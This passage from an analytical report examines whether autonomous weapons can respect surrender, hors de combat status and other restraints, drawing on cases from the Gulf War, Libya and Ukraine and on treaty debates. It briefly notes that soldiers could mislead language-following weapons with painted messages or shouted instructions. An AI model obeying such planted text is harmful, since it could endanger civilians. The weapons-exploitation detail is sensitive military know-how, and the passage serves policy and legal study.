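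The enemy can also exploit the demand. Soldiers who know it gives them a minute can use that time to run, or they can use the trick Sparrow worried about and keep their hands up until the drone has to leave. Either tactic would use up a sortie at little risk to them. As with warnings, designers can end the sequence as soon as anyone shoots. Commanders can also send a second drone to relieve the first, but neither measure removes the incentive to exploit the demand.

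The argument is strong when a drone is hovering over one exhausted man in a field who is not shooting and has nobody within range. It weakens with each friendly soldier or civilian he could hurt. On a crowded front, the condition "where the military cost is small" may exclude most encounters, and the commander who would have to accept that cost also decides whether it is small.

### Fighters who cannot hurt anyone

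Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that some enemy fighters are already hors de combat (out of the fight) even though they are healthy and armed and have made no move to surrender. Article 41 protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party", and the official commentary counts an enemy who is defenceless as already out of the fight, "whether or not he has laid down arms".

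Umbrello and Wood's main example, Tanker, is set in the 1991 Gulf War. A brigade of coalition tanks, far from any friendly troops or civilians, meets a platoon of Iraqi infantry in the desert. The Iraqis have only small arms, which cannot hurt the tanks, and no visible means of calling for help. The tank crews are relatively certain of all this. Umbrello and Wood argue that the Iraqis are out of combat and that the crews may not attack them.

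In Tanker with Trooper, coalition foot soldiers accompany the tanks. The Iraqis' position is now even more hopeless, but they are lawful targets because they can kill some of those soldiers. This is why Umbrello and Wood prefer "powerless" to the commentary's "defenceless". If being defenceless were enough to protect people from attack, it would protect almost everyone under an artillery barrage or an air strike, and armies routinely and lawfully attack such people.

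High-Value Target applies the idea to a fully autonomous Reaper drone that a commander sends to kill an insurgent leader. On the way, the drone passes over a company of heavily armed fighters, isolated in the hills, who cannot harm it. They are "arguably" out of combat, so the drone should leave them alone. If the commander also sends Navy SEALs by road, with the drone protecting them, the fighters become lawful targets.

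Under this theory, the tank crews may drive on, since protecting the Iraqis does not oblige anyone to capture them. But the crews may also order the Iraqis to throw down their rifles for the tanks to crush. After this surrender demand, the Iraqis must comply or lose their protection: "they must act the prisoner or the enemy". An armoured robot could make the same demand at almost no risk.

Umbrello and Wood's theory seems to protect soldiers on a supply train far from the front, whom everyone agrees an enemy may bomb. They admit that "there is no direct response which can be given" to this objection. They reply instead that the law is already inconsistent, because it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks. They also change the example to a train stuck behind a river whose bridges are all down, and argue that its crew is out of combat. They accept that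 people can reasonably disagree about who is in whose power, even in the Tanker case.

The main difficulty is deciding how far ahead to look when judging whether fighters are powerless. The fighters in the hills cannot hurt the Reaper, but they can walk down next week and ambush a convoy. Umbrello and Wood protect the trapped train only if the attacker can be fairly sure that the bridges will stay down, and by that standard the fighters in the hills are not powerless. If only the present moment counted, the theory would protect many soldiers who are marching, resting or training, and states do attack such soldiers. Buchan's narrower view is easier to defend. He argues that a person can be so completely in the enemy's power that an attack is unlawful even without physical capture, but that being badly outgunned is not enough.

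The theory also creates odd incentives, because it restricts the strongest machines most. Riflemen can shoot down a light drone, so they are not powerless against it, and its user is allowed to attack them. An army with an invulnerable robot could regain the right to attack by sending one vulnerable infantryman with it. The argument from the expendable machine applies better to cheap drones, whose loss matters little, so the two arguments mostly cover different weapons.

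Umbrello and Wood do not think software can yet make these judgements, and they want commanders to set the standard and adjust it as the situation changes. An army storming a city held by the enemy could treat all enemy fighters as in combat, except those who are surrendering or badly hurt, because even outmatched fighters can harm residents. Once the army holds the city, many more people are in its power. A crude version of the rule would be easy to program. For example, a settings file could forbid a drone from attacking infantry unless friendly troops are within ten kilometres, provided the drone has the friendly troops' positions. Establishing whether the infantry threatened any civilians would be much harder.

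### Accepting a surrender without hands

Buchan explains that the rule of surrender forbids attacking people who have surrendered but does not require anyone to detain them, so a drone could comply by flying away. The enemy would then keep the soldiers and probably their rifles. A machine that cannot detain people can instead keep them in view, as Musandu's rule for complying targets provides, direct them somewhere, and call for troops.

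Ukraine has tried accepting surrenders by drone, using human operators. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023) describes its "I Want to Live" programme, which Russian soldiers can contact by telephone or chatbot. A soldier gets instructions and goes to a meeting place. When a quadcopter arrives, he faces it and raises both hands. The operator moves it up and down to acknowledge the signal, then flies it slowly towards Ukrainian troops, and the soldier follows.

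Lawyers disagree about when a surrender to a drone takes effect. One view is that an aircraft cannot take anyone into custody, so a soldier has not surrendered until he reaches troops on the ground. Articles of War rejects this and compares the drone operator to a lone infantryman sent out to escort prisoners. It adds that the drone need not be armed, since twenty soldiers could surrender to an unarmed medic.

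The timing of a surrender matters because people who have fallen into the enemy's power are prisoners of war, and their captor must protect, feed and shelter them and treat their wounds. If they cannot reach a collection point for days, the captor might have to drop supplies to them, and would have to tell its other units not to shoot at them. Under American doctrine, the inconvenience of guarding prisoners is no reason to refuse their surrender.

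A remotely operated drone is comparable to an infantryman because its operator watches the surrendering soldier, understands him and answers. A fully autonomous drone could imitate some of this, and it could strike without a radio link, but without one nobody would learn that it had prisoners or come for them.

Buchan finds that states treat a surrendering person's refusal to follow reasonable orders, such as to kneel or stand still, as a hostile act that ends their protection from attack. During the Falklands war, the head of the British army's legal service advised that troops still under fire could stay where they were and order surrendering Argentines to come to them, as long as this did not expose the Argentines to crossfire. A drone could lawfully give the same order, provided that the route did not cross a minefield.

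This rule would be dangerous in software. A man who misunderstands a drone's movements, or has a broken ankle, may seem to be disobeying. A human captor would shout again or point. Unless the man commits a hostile act, the drone should repeat the order and then refer the case to a person.

Machines do have one advantage here. An army can send a robot forward first and have the enemy leave their weapons and walk 200 metres towards it. If the surrender is a trick, or there is a misunderstanding like the one at Goose Green, the army is then much more likely to lose only the robot.

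### When the drone has to leave

Suppose four soldiers surrender to a quadcopter with twelve minutes of battery left, and the nearest friendly troops are an hour away. A relay of six drones, each able to stay for ten minutes, could cover most of the gap. Without a relay, the drone has to leave the soldiers behind, perhaps after telling them to wait.

They remain protected as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape, but it is unclear what counts as escaping when nobody is holding them. The official commentary treats trying to communicate with one's own side as a hostile act. On a literal reading, a man could lose his protection for radioing his unit to fetch a wounded friend.

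The men may also pick up their rifles again if nobody comes, which would make them lawful targets once more. Their surrender would not be perfidious unless they had faked it in order to kill, wound or capture someone. But a drone crew that recognises them in a trench the next morning will probably conclude that the surrender was a trick, and may be slower to believe the next one. The army's failure to collect the earlier group would then endanger soldiers who really want to surrender.

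An army can reduce the problem by disarming people it cannot collect. The drone could order them to pile up their rifles and walk away, then drop a grenade on the pile. The tank crews in *Tanker* do something similar when they crush rifles under their tracks. The men could find new rifles later, but probably not within an hour.

The law on perfidy also protects a machine less than it protects a soldier. Troops who fake surrender to destroy a robot, without hurting or capturing anyone, have arguably not committed perfidy, although misusing a white flag is separately forbidden. They would clearly commit perfidy if they opened fire on the soldiers who came to collect them.

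### People who surrendered to machines

Several well-known cases involve people surrendering to aircraft or robots, but in each of them human beings were in control.

| Case | What people surrendered to | Who was in control |
|---|---|---|
| Faylaka Island, Kuwait, 1991 | An unarmed Pioneer drone from the US battleship *Wisconsin* | A remote crew |
| Iraq, 2007 | An Apache helicopter | The crew on board, who killed the two men after receiving legal advice |
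| Ukraine, 2022 | A quadcopter in the "I Want to Live" programme | A remote operator |
| Near Bakhmut, Ukraine, 2023 | A quadcopter that had been attacking the soldier | Remote pilots |
| Kharkiv region, Ukraine, 2025 | Ground robots and drones | Remote operators, by the Ukrainian unit's own account |

On Faylaka Island, Iraqi soldiers waved white cloth at a drone that spotted targets for a battleship's guns. Their surrender depended on the people watching the drone's video. There was no demand for surrender, but the soldiers had good reason to expect shelling after the drone appeared.

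The Apache crew already understood that the two men wanted to surrender when they received the lawyer's advice, so the mistake was in the legal judgement, not in recognising the surrender. If a programmer built the same mistake into a drone, the drone would repeat it whenever someone tried to surrender to it.

The "I Want to Live" programme had received 1.2 million inquiries by early 2023, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Articles of War notes that it was unclear how many Russians had surrendered through it, and that a video released in November 2022 confirmed one surrender. An inquiry takes little effort and may come from a journalist or a soldier's mother, so the total is weak evidence of how many soldiers surrendered.

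The Bakhmut case is closer to what an autonomous weapon would face. A Russian soldier alone in a trench gestured to the drones attacking him that he wanted to live. The Ukrainian pilots stopped, dropped him a note telling him to follow a drone, and led him to their lines. He had not arranged his surrender in advance and had to improvise his gestures, and he survived because the pilots were watching and changed their minds about attacking him.

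In the 2025 case, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers without sending infantry into the attack. By its account, a ground robot carrying explosives hit their shelter, and the men gave up when a second one approached. This is probably the closest case in the table to a surrender demand, since the second robot's approach made the threat obvious without words.

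These cases show that frightened soldiers will surrender to a machine and that a machine can lead them to captivity by its movements alone, but not that software could have recognised any of the surrenders. They also do not show how often drones kill people who are trying to surrender, because armies publish the successes. Prearranged surrender looks easiest to automate, because a drone without a warhead could fly to known coordinates, check for one standing man with his hands up, and lead him along a safe route.

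### When using such a weapon denies quarter

An artillery shell cannot accept surrender, but firing one does not deny quarter. Article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors, threatening this, or conducting "hostilities on this basis". The third prohibition matters most for autonomous weapons, because a commander who gives no such order and makes no such threat could still use a weapon that attacks people even if they surrender.

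Writers disagree about how easily this happens. The ICRC sees the greatest danger in swarms and other large-scale use, but it also cites the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu, who argues that deploying lethal autonomous weapons that cannot identify and spare victims of war would itself contradict the prohibition. A reported Ukrainian test raises the same question on a small scale. Sari reports in *Autonomous Lethal Drones* that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the chief executive of a drone manufacturer, said ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in mid-2024 and attacked whatever targets their onboard AI found in a set zone. The drones had no data link and sent no video.

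He is the only source for this account, and Sari is sceptical of it, partly because it would be strange to test a weapon without recording how it performed. But Sari thinks that if the story is true and the drones could not recognise surrender, using them may have been unlawful even if no Russian tried to surrender, because the rule concerns the basis on which an army fights.

Using more drones endangers people trying to surrender in two ways. First, it makes wrongful strikes more likely. Suppose that each drone has a 5% chance of striking someone who is trying to surrender. With ten drones, there is about a 60% chance that this never happens. With 1,000, a commander should expect it about 50 times and can hardly call it an accident. Second, and more importantly, it can remove other chances to surrender. Soldiers who survive a single missile strike can still surrender to the infantry who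 arrive afterwards, but soldiers in a trench have nobody to surrender to if drones that ignore raised hands cover every path out for three days.

The best test is probably whether enemy soldiers still have a realistic way to surrender to the force as a whole. Even ten drones could fail this test if they were the only force the enemy ever met. A force with a thousand drones could pass if the commander kept a route open, for example by excluding a marked road from the drones' permitted area and posting troops at the end of it. An announcement telling soldiers to leave by that road would then be a surrender demand made by people, and the drones would not need to understand it. The road has to stay open, because if the commander closes it at noon and sends in weapons that cannot recognise surrender, the announcement starts to resemble the medieval ultimatum.

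Denial of quarter is also useful to prosecutors because the rule applies to how the commander chose to fight, and the commander knows whether the weapons can recognise surrender. Umbrello and Wood point out that attacking someone who is hors de combat is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the person is hors de combat. A commander whose drones send back no video will never know that a particular man had his hands up.

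An army can avoid most of these problems by keeping autonomous weapons away from people. *Beyond Deadlock* (Zając 2022) proposes a moratorium on letting them choose human targets, partly because of the outcry if one shot a surrendering soldier. Under the moratorium, they could still attack targets that commanders had marked, or equipment such as tanks and warships. Zając argues that most equipment remains a lawful target even after its crew surrenders. That is true of an empty tank, but a missile aimed at a tank will also kill any crew standing on top with their hands up.

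## What range of conduct is realistic

Whether an autonomous weapon can follow a restraint depends mostly on what the weapon has to determine. Some restraints need only a clock, a map or a simple signature such as a radar signal. Others need software that reliably recognises what the sensors pick up. The hardest require the weapon to infer what a person intends, or to judge how much harm is too much.

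### From clocks to value judgements

The table places the main restraints on this scale and gives their publicly known status in late 2026. Armies may have secret versions of some.

| Restraint | What the machine needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off or disarm after a set time | Clock or battery | Fielded |
| Fire only within a set area or sector | Map or bearing | Fielded |
| Attack only radar emitters | Signature | Fielded |
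| Attack only certain kinds of vehicle | Perception | Fielded, but error rates are hard to find |
| Challenge an intruder aloud | Perception | Built into a few sentry guns |
| Hold fire on someone with raised hands | Perception | Research on cooperative people; disputed claims about one sentry gun |
| Spare a tank whose crew has surrendered | Perception | Neither fielded nor tested |
| Spare wounded people who make no sign | Perception and inference | Research for medics, not for weapons |
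| Recognise hostile intent | Reading of intention | Neither fielded nor tested, except through crude signs such as crossing a line |
| Judge whether civilian harm is excessive | Value judgement | Simulated, using limits that people chose beforehand |

People can often replace a difficult judgement with a simpler rule before they launch a weapon. No weapon can judge whether a strike in a village would be excessive, but a commander can exclude the village from the permitted area, so that the weapon only has to check locations against a map. Most of the restraint in today's weapons comes from decisions like this. The method fails where soldiers and civilians use the same streets, because a boundary on a map can't separate them.

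Map-based restraints have also become harder to jam. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones can find their position by comparing roads, rivers and other features with satellite images loaded before the flight. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to terrain in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. A drone that navigates this way can respect a boundary without satellite signals, at least over ground with enough landmarks.

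### Guns that defend ships and bases

Supervised defences have the longest record. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a SIPRI survey that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Most protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles.

*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023) explains why guns such as the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper have caused relatively little concern. They stay in one place, so the user knows roughly where they will fire. The user is also close enough to notice changes, and a projectile in the sky is a simple target profile. The guns work because other objects in the sky rarely look like missiles, not because the guns are good at telling objects apart.

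A gun that fires automatically can shoot at the wrong target. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

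The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to respond. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded signal from friendly radars, was not working. On 2 April, another battery destroyed a US Navy Hornet after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

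Human supervision did not prevent either shootdown. According to the ICRC's report, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, time to intervene and a means of doing so. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but it had little time and little awareness of the situation, since the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles were too broad, and that its crews had learned to react fast and trust the system.

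The Iraqi air force flew no missions in that war, while the coalition flew about 41,000, so any aircraft that a Patriot detected was almost certainly friendly. A rule against attacking aircraft would still not have protected the two aircraft, because the software had labelled both as missiles.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* mentions identification equipment as one reason weapons can easily tell military aircraft from airliners. That is reasonable for airliners, but an aircraft's failure to reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, just as silence after a spoken challenge is poor evidence that a person is.

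### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The case that made autonomous weapons front-page news is much less certain. In March 2021 a UN panel described an offensive in Libya a year earlier by forces of the Government of National Accord. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the panel as saying that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel added that users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data link.

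The passage does not establish that a machine chose a human target. The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon hit whom, and a drone that can attack without a link may still have had one. The same offensive also used howitzers and rockets. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use, while Jack McDonald of King's College London answered that the Kargu-2 can work that way but nobody knows whether it did. The manufacturer disputes that the weapon was autonomous, although it advertised machine learning for use against targets including people.

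Kallenborn also pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether or not a person is guiding it, so witnesses on the ground could not have told the difference. Only data from the drones or an admission by their users could show whether a person was guiding them, and neither is public.

### Drones over Ukraine

The most common form of autonomy in Ukraine is automatic final guidance, in which a person chooses the target and software flies the last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot steered the drone towards an old car, selected the car on a screen and let go of the controls. The drone then followed the car as it moved. The software can take over for the last 500 metres.

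By the usual definition this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target, but it raises some of the same problems. A drone flying at, say, 30 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in about 17 seconds, long enough for a driver to jump out and raise his hands. The pilot can turn the drone away only if the radio link still works, and armies buy AI guidance largely because the link often fails near the target. Trench Art reports that such guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and among longer-range, fixed-wing ones in 2026, mainly to counter jamming.

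Other drones go further. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones can pick out a target from a database and strike it with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Janes reported in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet's software can detect, track and attack targets by itself. Janes does not say how often a person had already picked the target, so the number of strikes in which the software chose it could be anywhere from very few to several thousand.

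The best-documented strike in which a drone apparently chose its own final target killed three civilians. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on the findings of Ukrainian officials and experts, who believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left the final choice of target to its software. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

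The evidence is fairly strong, although it comes from one side of the war. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. A pilot could still have steered them through fibre-optic cables, as both armies also do. But investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the drones. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike reportedly held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of target to attack. The New York Times did not publish pictures of that drone's wreckage, but its reporters photographed the computers in two other drones.

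If this account is right, the drone mostly stayed within its limits. It flew to the place its operator had chosen and searched for the objects its developers had programmed it to find. Neither limit protected anyone, because the place was a petrol station in a city, and a propane tank looks the same whether soldiers or motorists use it. With better perception, the drone would have flown round the building and hit the tanks, which might have killed more people.

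Reports of other autonomous strikes are less detailed. In *Ukraine*, Toggweiler reports that a Ukrainian unit's autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck in a "test" two years earlier. This may be the test near Bakhmut that the drone manufacturer Kokhanovskyy described. Ukraine's former defence minister said the country has also tested drones that select their own targets in Crimea. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

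In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) still described weapons completely beyond human control as largely a "conceptual possibility". Strictly, that may still be true, because people chose the petrol station. But the Molniya had no antenna, so nobody could call it back once it was in the air.

None of these accounts mentions a drone with a built-in warning or a check for surrender. The Lupynis software recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects as targets. Among weapons that can shoot at people, only the sentry guns have a documented warning function.

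### Why weapons behave differently in the field

The ICRC's report distinguishes reliability (how rarely a system fails) from predictability (how well people can foresee what it will do in a particular situation). A weapon that rarely fails can still surprise its users, because it is triggered by its surroundings, which nobody controls.

An autonomous weapon's surroundings sometimes differ from its training data. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. That probably harmed nobody, but a similar swerve in a town could send the drone into a bus. One video is not enough to estimate an error rate, and armies choose which videos to release.

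The enemy also tries to cause errors. A drone that strikes a decoy, such as a plywood tank, wastes its warhead but poses little danger to civilians unless they are nearby. Disguising real military vehicles as civilian ones is more dangerous, because it gives commanders a reason to add civilian vehicle types to the target list.

Jamming removes any restraint that depends on asking an operator. The usual remedy is a drone that needs no radio link, but this can also endanger civilians. Three days before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas might evade early warning from conventional drone detectors. Many of these detectors work by picking up radio signals, so a drone that sends none may arrive before anyone has been told to take cover.

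Weapons can also set each other off, as the *Jarrett*'s gun and the *Missouri*'s chaff did. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked onto the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. These forces were on the same side and had good reason to coordinate. Opposing forces do not tell each other how their weapons work, so nobody can test what two hostile swarms will do when they meet.

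Finally, users may loosen the settings under pressure. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will displace human decisions about proportionate force and protecting civilians. One reason to share this fear is that commanders are more likely to hear about missed targets than mistaken strikes. A tank that the drone passed up may kill their own soldiers the next morning, but if the drone bombs a tractor thirty kilometres behind the front and sends back no video, they may never find out. Commanders who see only the harm caused by caution will keep lowering the threshold for attack, even if they have no wish to harm civilians.

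### Are soldiers any better?

The record looks bad, but soldiers make terrible mistakes too, and Arkin argues that machines could eventually do better. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* gives six reasons for this optimism. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire while it gathers more information. It does not get frightened, angry or exhausted. It should eventually have better sensors and combine information faster. It is not subject to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts one's expectations. It could also report violations by the soldiers it works with.

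The roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that sensors could tell that something was human but not much else, that the law has no definition of a civilian that programmers can turn into code, and that common-sense reasoning about a battlefield is probably beyond computation. Progress in AI has badly weakened his first and third objections. The second still has force, because Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who are not members of the armed forces or certain other fighters, and no visible feature is common to all civilians.

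The argument that machines can hold fire because they do not fear death has a different weakness. It supports removing people from danger, which remotely piloted drones already do, and a pilot in a bunker can wait as long as an autonomous weapon can. Autonomy helps only where the control link fails or there are too few pilots. Even then, the weapon holds fire only if its developers programmed it to, and a Molniya drone without an antenna does not.

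Machines can also show something like scenario fulfilment, with the bias in their classification criteria instead of in a soldier's mind. The Patriot's designers expected fast objects on certain paths to be missiles, so its software classified two aircraft as missiles.

Trabucco and Heller mainly complain that critics examine the machine's errors but assume that soldiers comply with the law. They want researchers to break each legal task into steps and test how well people and machines perform each step. In one example, an attacker sees women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker has to recognise that they are wearing ordinary clothes with no military sign, cutting grass rather than digging a trench, and holding sickles rather than rifles.

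Soldiers could fail at any of these steps. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and stress make people worse at such tasks. Trabucco and Heller also cite an experiment in which people who had the opportunity to use a gun were more likely to mistake objects in other people's hands for guns. Having a gun available would not bias a machine in this way, but the machine might still mistake a sickle for a rifle because its training data included too few sickles.

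Their battlefield statistics are less helpful. They report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, or 77%. The share is so high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight, and it doesn't measure how often gunners who looked at a friendly vehicle mistook it for an enemy. They also write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war. Since insurgents caused most civilian casualties, the figure presumably covers only those that international forces caused.

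A fair comparison needs the number of errors per encounter for both soldiers and machines under similar conditions. No such figures appear to be public, and Trabucco and Heller accept that nobody can yet give a conclusive answer. They think machines might eventually do better in some situations, which seems likely for narrow tasks such as telling a sickle from a rifle in good light.

In principle, autonomous weapons and soldiers should be judged by the same standard. The UN investigator Christof Heyns took a similar view in 2013, reporting the argument that the yardstick should be human conduct, "which is not always a very high standard". But a weapon with a lower error rate can still claim more victims if it is used more often. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack someone in 2% of encounters and drones do so in only 1%. Soldiers would make two such mistakes in 100 encounters, but drones would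 make ten if they were cheap enough for the army to seek out 1,000.

Software errors also repeat. A tired soldier may mistake a sickle for a rifle once, whereas a flaw in recognition software affects every drone that carries it until someone notices. But an army that finds the flaw can correct it in all its drones within days, which no army has ever been able to do with its soldiers.

### The bomb and the flawed drone

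A flawed machine can still be the more restrained choice if the alternative is worse. Wood's Urban HQ example is a good test because both ways of attacking the command centre, a bomb and an armed drone, would kill civilians. The bomb would kill everyone in the building, including five to ten civilians, and might slightly endanger a few dozen workers in the office building next door. The drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians whom it wrongly took to be armed. Wood assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths.

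On these numbers the drone is clearly better than the bomb, even if the estimate of its errors is wrong. As long as it stays inside the building, it can kill only the civilians there, all of whom the bomb would kill anyway. This simple limit on where it can fly makes its poor perception tolerable. If the drone flies out of a window and into the offices next door, it could mistake dozens more people for soldiers, and the comparison with the bomb no longer holds.

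The drone could also do much better than Wood supposes. Wood writes that it would kill every soldier because it recognises combat dress with high reliability. The errors come from its less reliable recognition of weapons. If all the soldiers inside wear uniform, the commander could set the drone to attack only people in uniform, which would spare most of the cleaners and secretaries without losing any military advantage. This setting would miss a guard in plain clothes, but a commander who has to weigh three to five expected deaths against military advantage should first ask whether the drone needs to target people by recognising weapons.

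Surrender is the harder problem. A bomb kills everyone in the building before they can give up, but a drone going from room to room gives people time, and some officers will put up their hands when it comes through the door. Wood describes a drone that is expected to kill every soldier inside, which would have to include them, but also holds that a weapon must be able to recognise and respond to a clear expression of surrender. A drone that cannot do this might break a rule that the bomb does not, even if it kills fewer people.

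The better conclusion is that a weapon used on people at close range needs more restraints than one that is not, rather than that the commander should use the bomb. Indoors, at a range of a few metres, raised hands are also about as easy to recognise as they ever will be.

### Weapons that can hold a conversation

Multimodal AI models, which work with speech and images as well as text, could help most where current weapons cannot reliably identify what a person is doing. While a recorded message can only order a man to halt, a model could ask him whether he is hurt, explain in his own language where to put his rifle, and understand him if he shouts back that it is strapped to his arm. It might also understand gestures that are not on a predefined list of surrender signs, such as those the Russian soldier improvised near Bakhmut.

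No public account describes a fielded autonomous weapon that does this. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis drone, told NPR that its AI is "very different" from the kind that runs in data centres and powers chatbots such as Claude. The drone uses simpler tools to recognise images and steer.

The obstacles are mostly size and time. The computers in the Molniyas cost a few hundred dollars, and the leading models need far more powerful machines. A drone with a good radio link could use a model in a data centre, but the same link could connect a human operator. The model would be useful mainly when there were too few operators, for example if a hundred people wanted to surrender at once and only five operators were available.

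A sentry post is a more promising place to start, because it has mains power and a cable. An intruder on foot may also take seven minutes to reach the stop line. Even the slow small models that Li and colleagues ran on a laptop could manage several exchanges in that time, though they would be too slow for an intruder in a car. Models and chips are improving quickly, so these limits may not last long.

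The new errors could last longer. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and their image model identified the apple as an iPod. Today's models are harder to fool that way, but software that follows language can be misled by it. Soldiers could paint a false message on a lorry or shout instructions at the machine. An enemy might also cause it to classify the people in the next house as combatants.

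A fluent voice can also make people trust the machine too much. Someone who hears a perfect sentence in their own dialect will assume the speaker has understood their reply, and may stop waving or walk forward when they should stay still. The machine might tell a man he is safe while another drone, out of radio contact, is already heading for him, and after a few such cases people would stop believing the voice.

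Conversation helps least with value judgements. A 2026 model can give a careful answer when asked whether fifteen civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a given bridge, perhaps a better one than a tired officer could. But lawyers disagree about such cases, so testers have no agreed answers against which to measure the model's errors, and a commander who relied on it would be trusting a judgement that nobody knew how to check.

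Designers could get much of the benefit of conversation at lower risk by allowing what a person says to stop or delay an attack, but never allowing what they say or fail to say to start one. Some enemies would talk their way out of being shot. That is a minor drawback for a machine guarding a fence, since it can keep them talking until a guard arrives.

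## Whether built-in restraint should be required, and how it could be checked

Engineers can give an autonomous weapon a timer, a boundary and an abort control. Only the treaties on mines and cluster munitions require restraints of this kind, and states disagree about whether a broader treaty should. If one did, its members would need a way to check whether a weapon contained the restraints its owner claimed.

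### Leaving it to existing law

According to Jurist, Russia argued at the UN arms conference in Geneva in November 2026 that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

There is a good case for relying on existing law. Sending a drone that can't tell soldiers from farmers into a village full of farmers is already unlawful, so a treaty against this would add little. A treaty banning the drone everywhere would also rule out desert missions where it poses almost no danger to civilians, and might lead a commander to use the bomb in Wood's example of the command centre instead. The general rules in existing law also apply to weapons not yet invented. A treaty has to define what it covers, and engineers may be able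 to redesign a weapon just enough to fall outside the definition.

This position relies heavily on legal review, which is its weak point. Article 36 does not bind every state, and states that review their weapons do so mostly in secret, with no outside body checking the results. Reviewers might also approve a weapon with no built-in time limit because they assume commanders will use it carefully.

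Supporters and opponents of a new treaty can both cite the Russian drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Existing law did not prevent the strike, but an army that sends a self-guided drone to a petrol station in a city would probably not have obeyed a new treaty either.

### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Supporters of a treaty usually propose a two-tier one that would ban weapons whose effects their users cannot predict or control, and limit the targets, area and duration of the others.

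Requiring built-in limits would give engineers a definite specification, which a duty to take "feasible precautions" does not. If a weapon must disarm itself within an hour, for example, engineers know what to build and testers can check whether it works. A treaty would also ease the competition between armies. An army that adopts strict limits on its own gives up some successful strikes and falls behind its enemy. If both adopt the same limits, neither falls behind, provided that each believes the other is complying.

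A maximum area and duration would be hard to set, because limits strict enough for farmland would needlessly forbid long missions over desert, where the same drone makes far fewer mistakes.

A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring weapons to have certain functions instead of setting numerical limits. Every autonomous weapon would need a working boundary, timer and strike cap, which the commander would have to set for each mission. This would place little burden on armies, but it would also achieve less, because a reckless commander could draw the boundary around a city. That weakness supports the case for fixed maximums, at least for weapons that nobody can recall.

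### Banning weapons that target people

The ICRC and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want autonomous weapons that target people banned and other autonomous weapons restricted. Stop Killer Robots complained that the November outcome delayed such a ban. Both argue that a person's legal protection can change within seconds or be invisible to sensors, so nobody can write a target profile in advance that matches only people who can lawfully be attacked. As with anti-personnel mines, limits on area and time do not help the protected people the weapon encounters.

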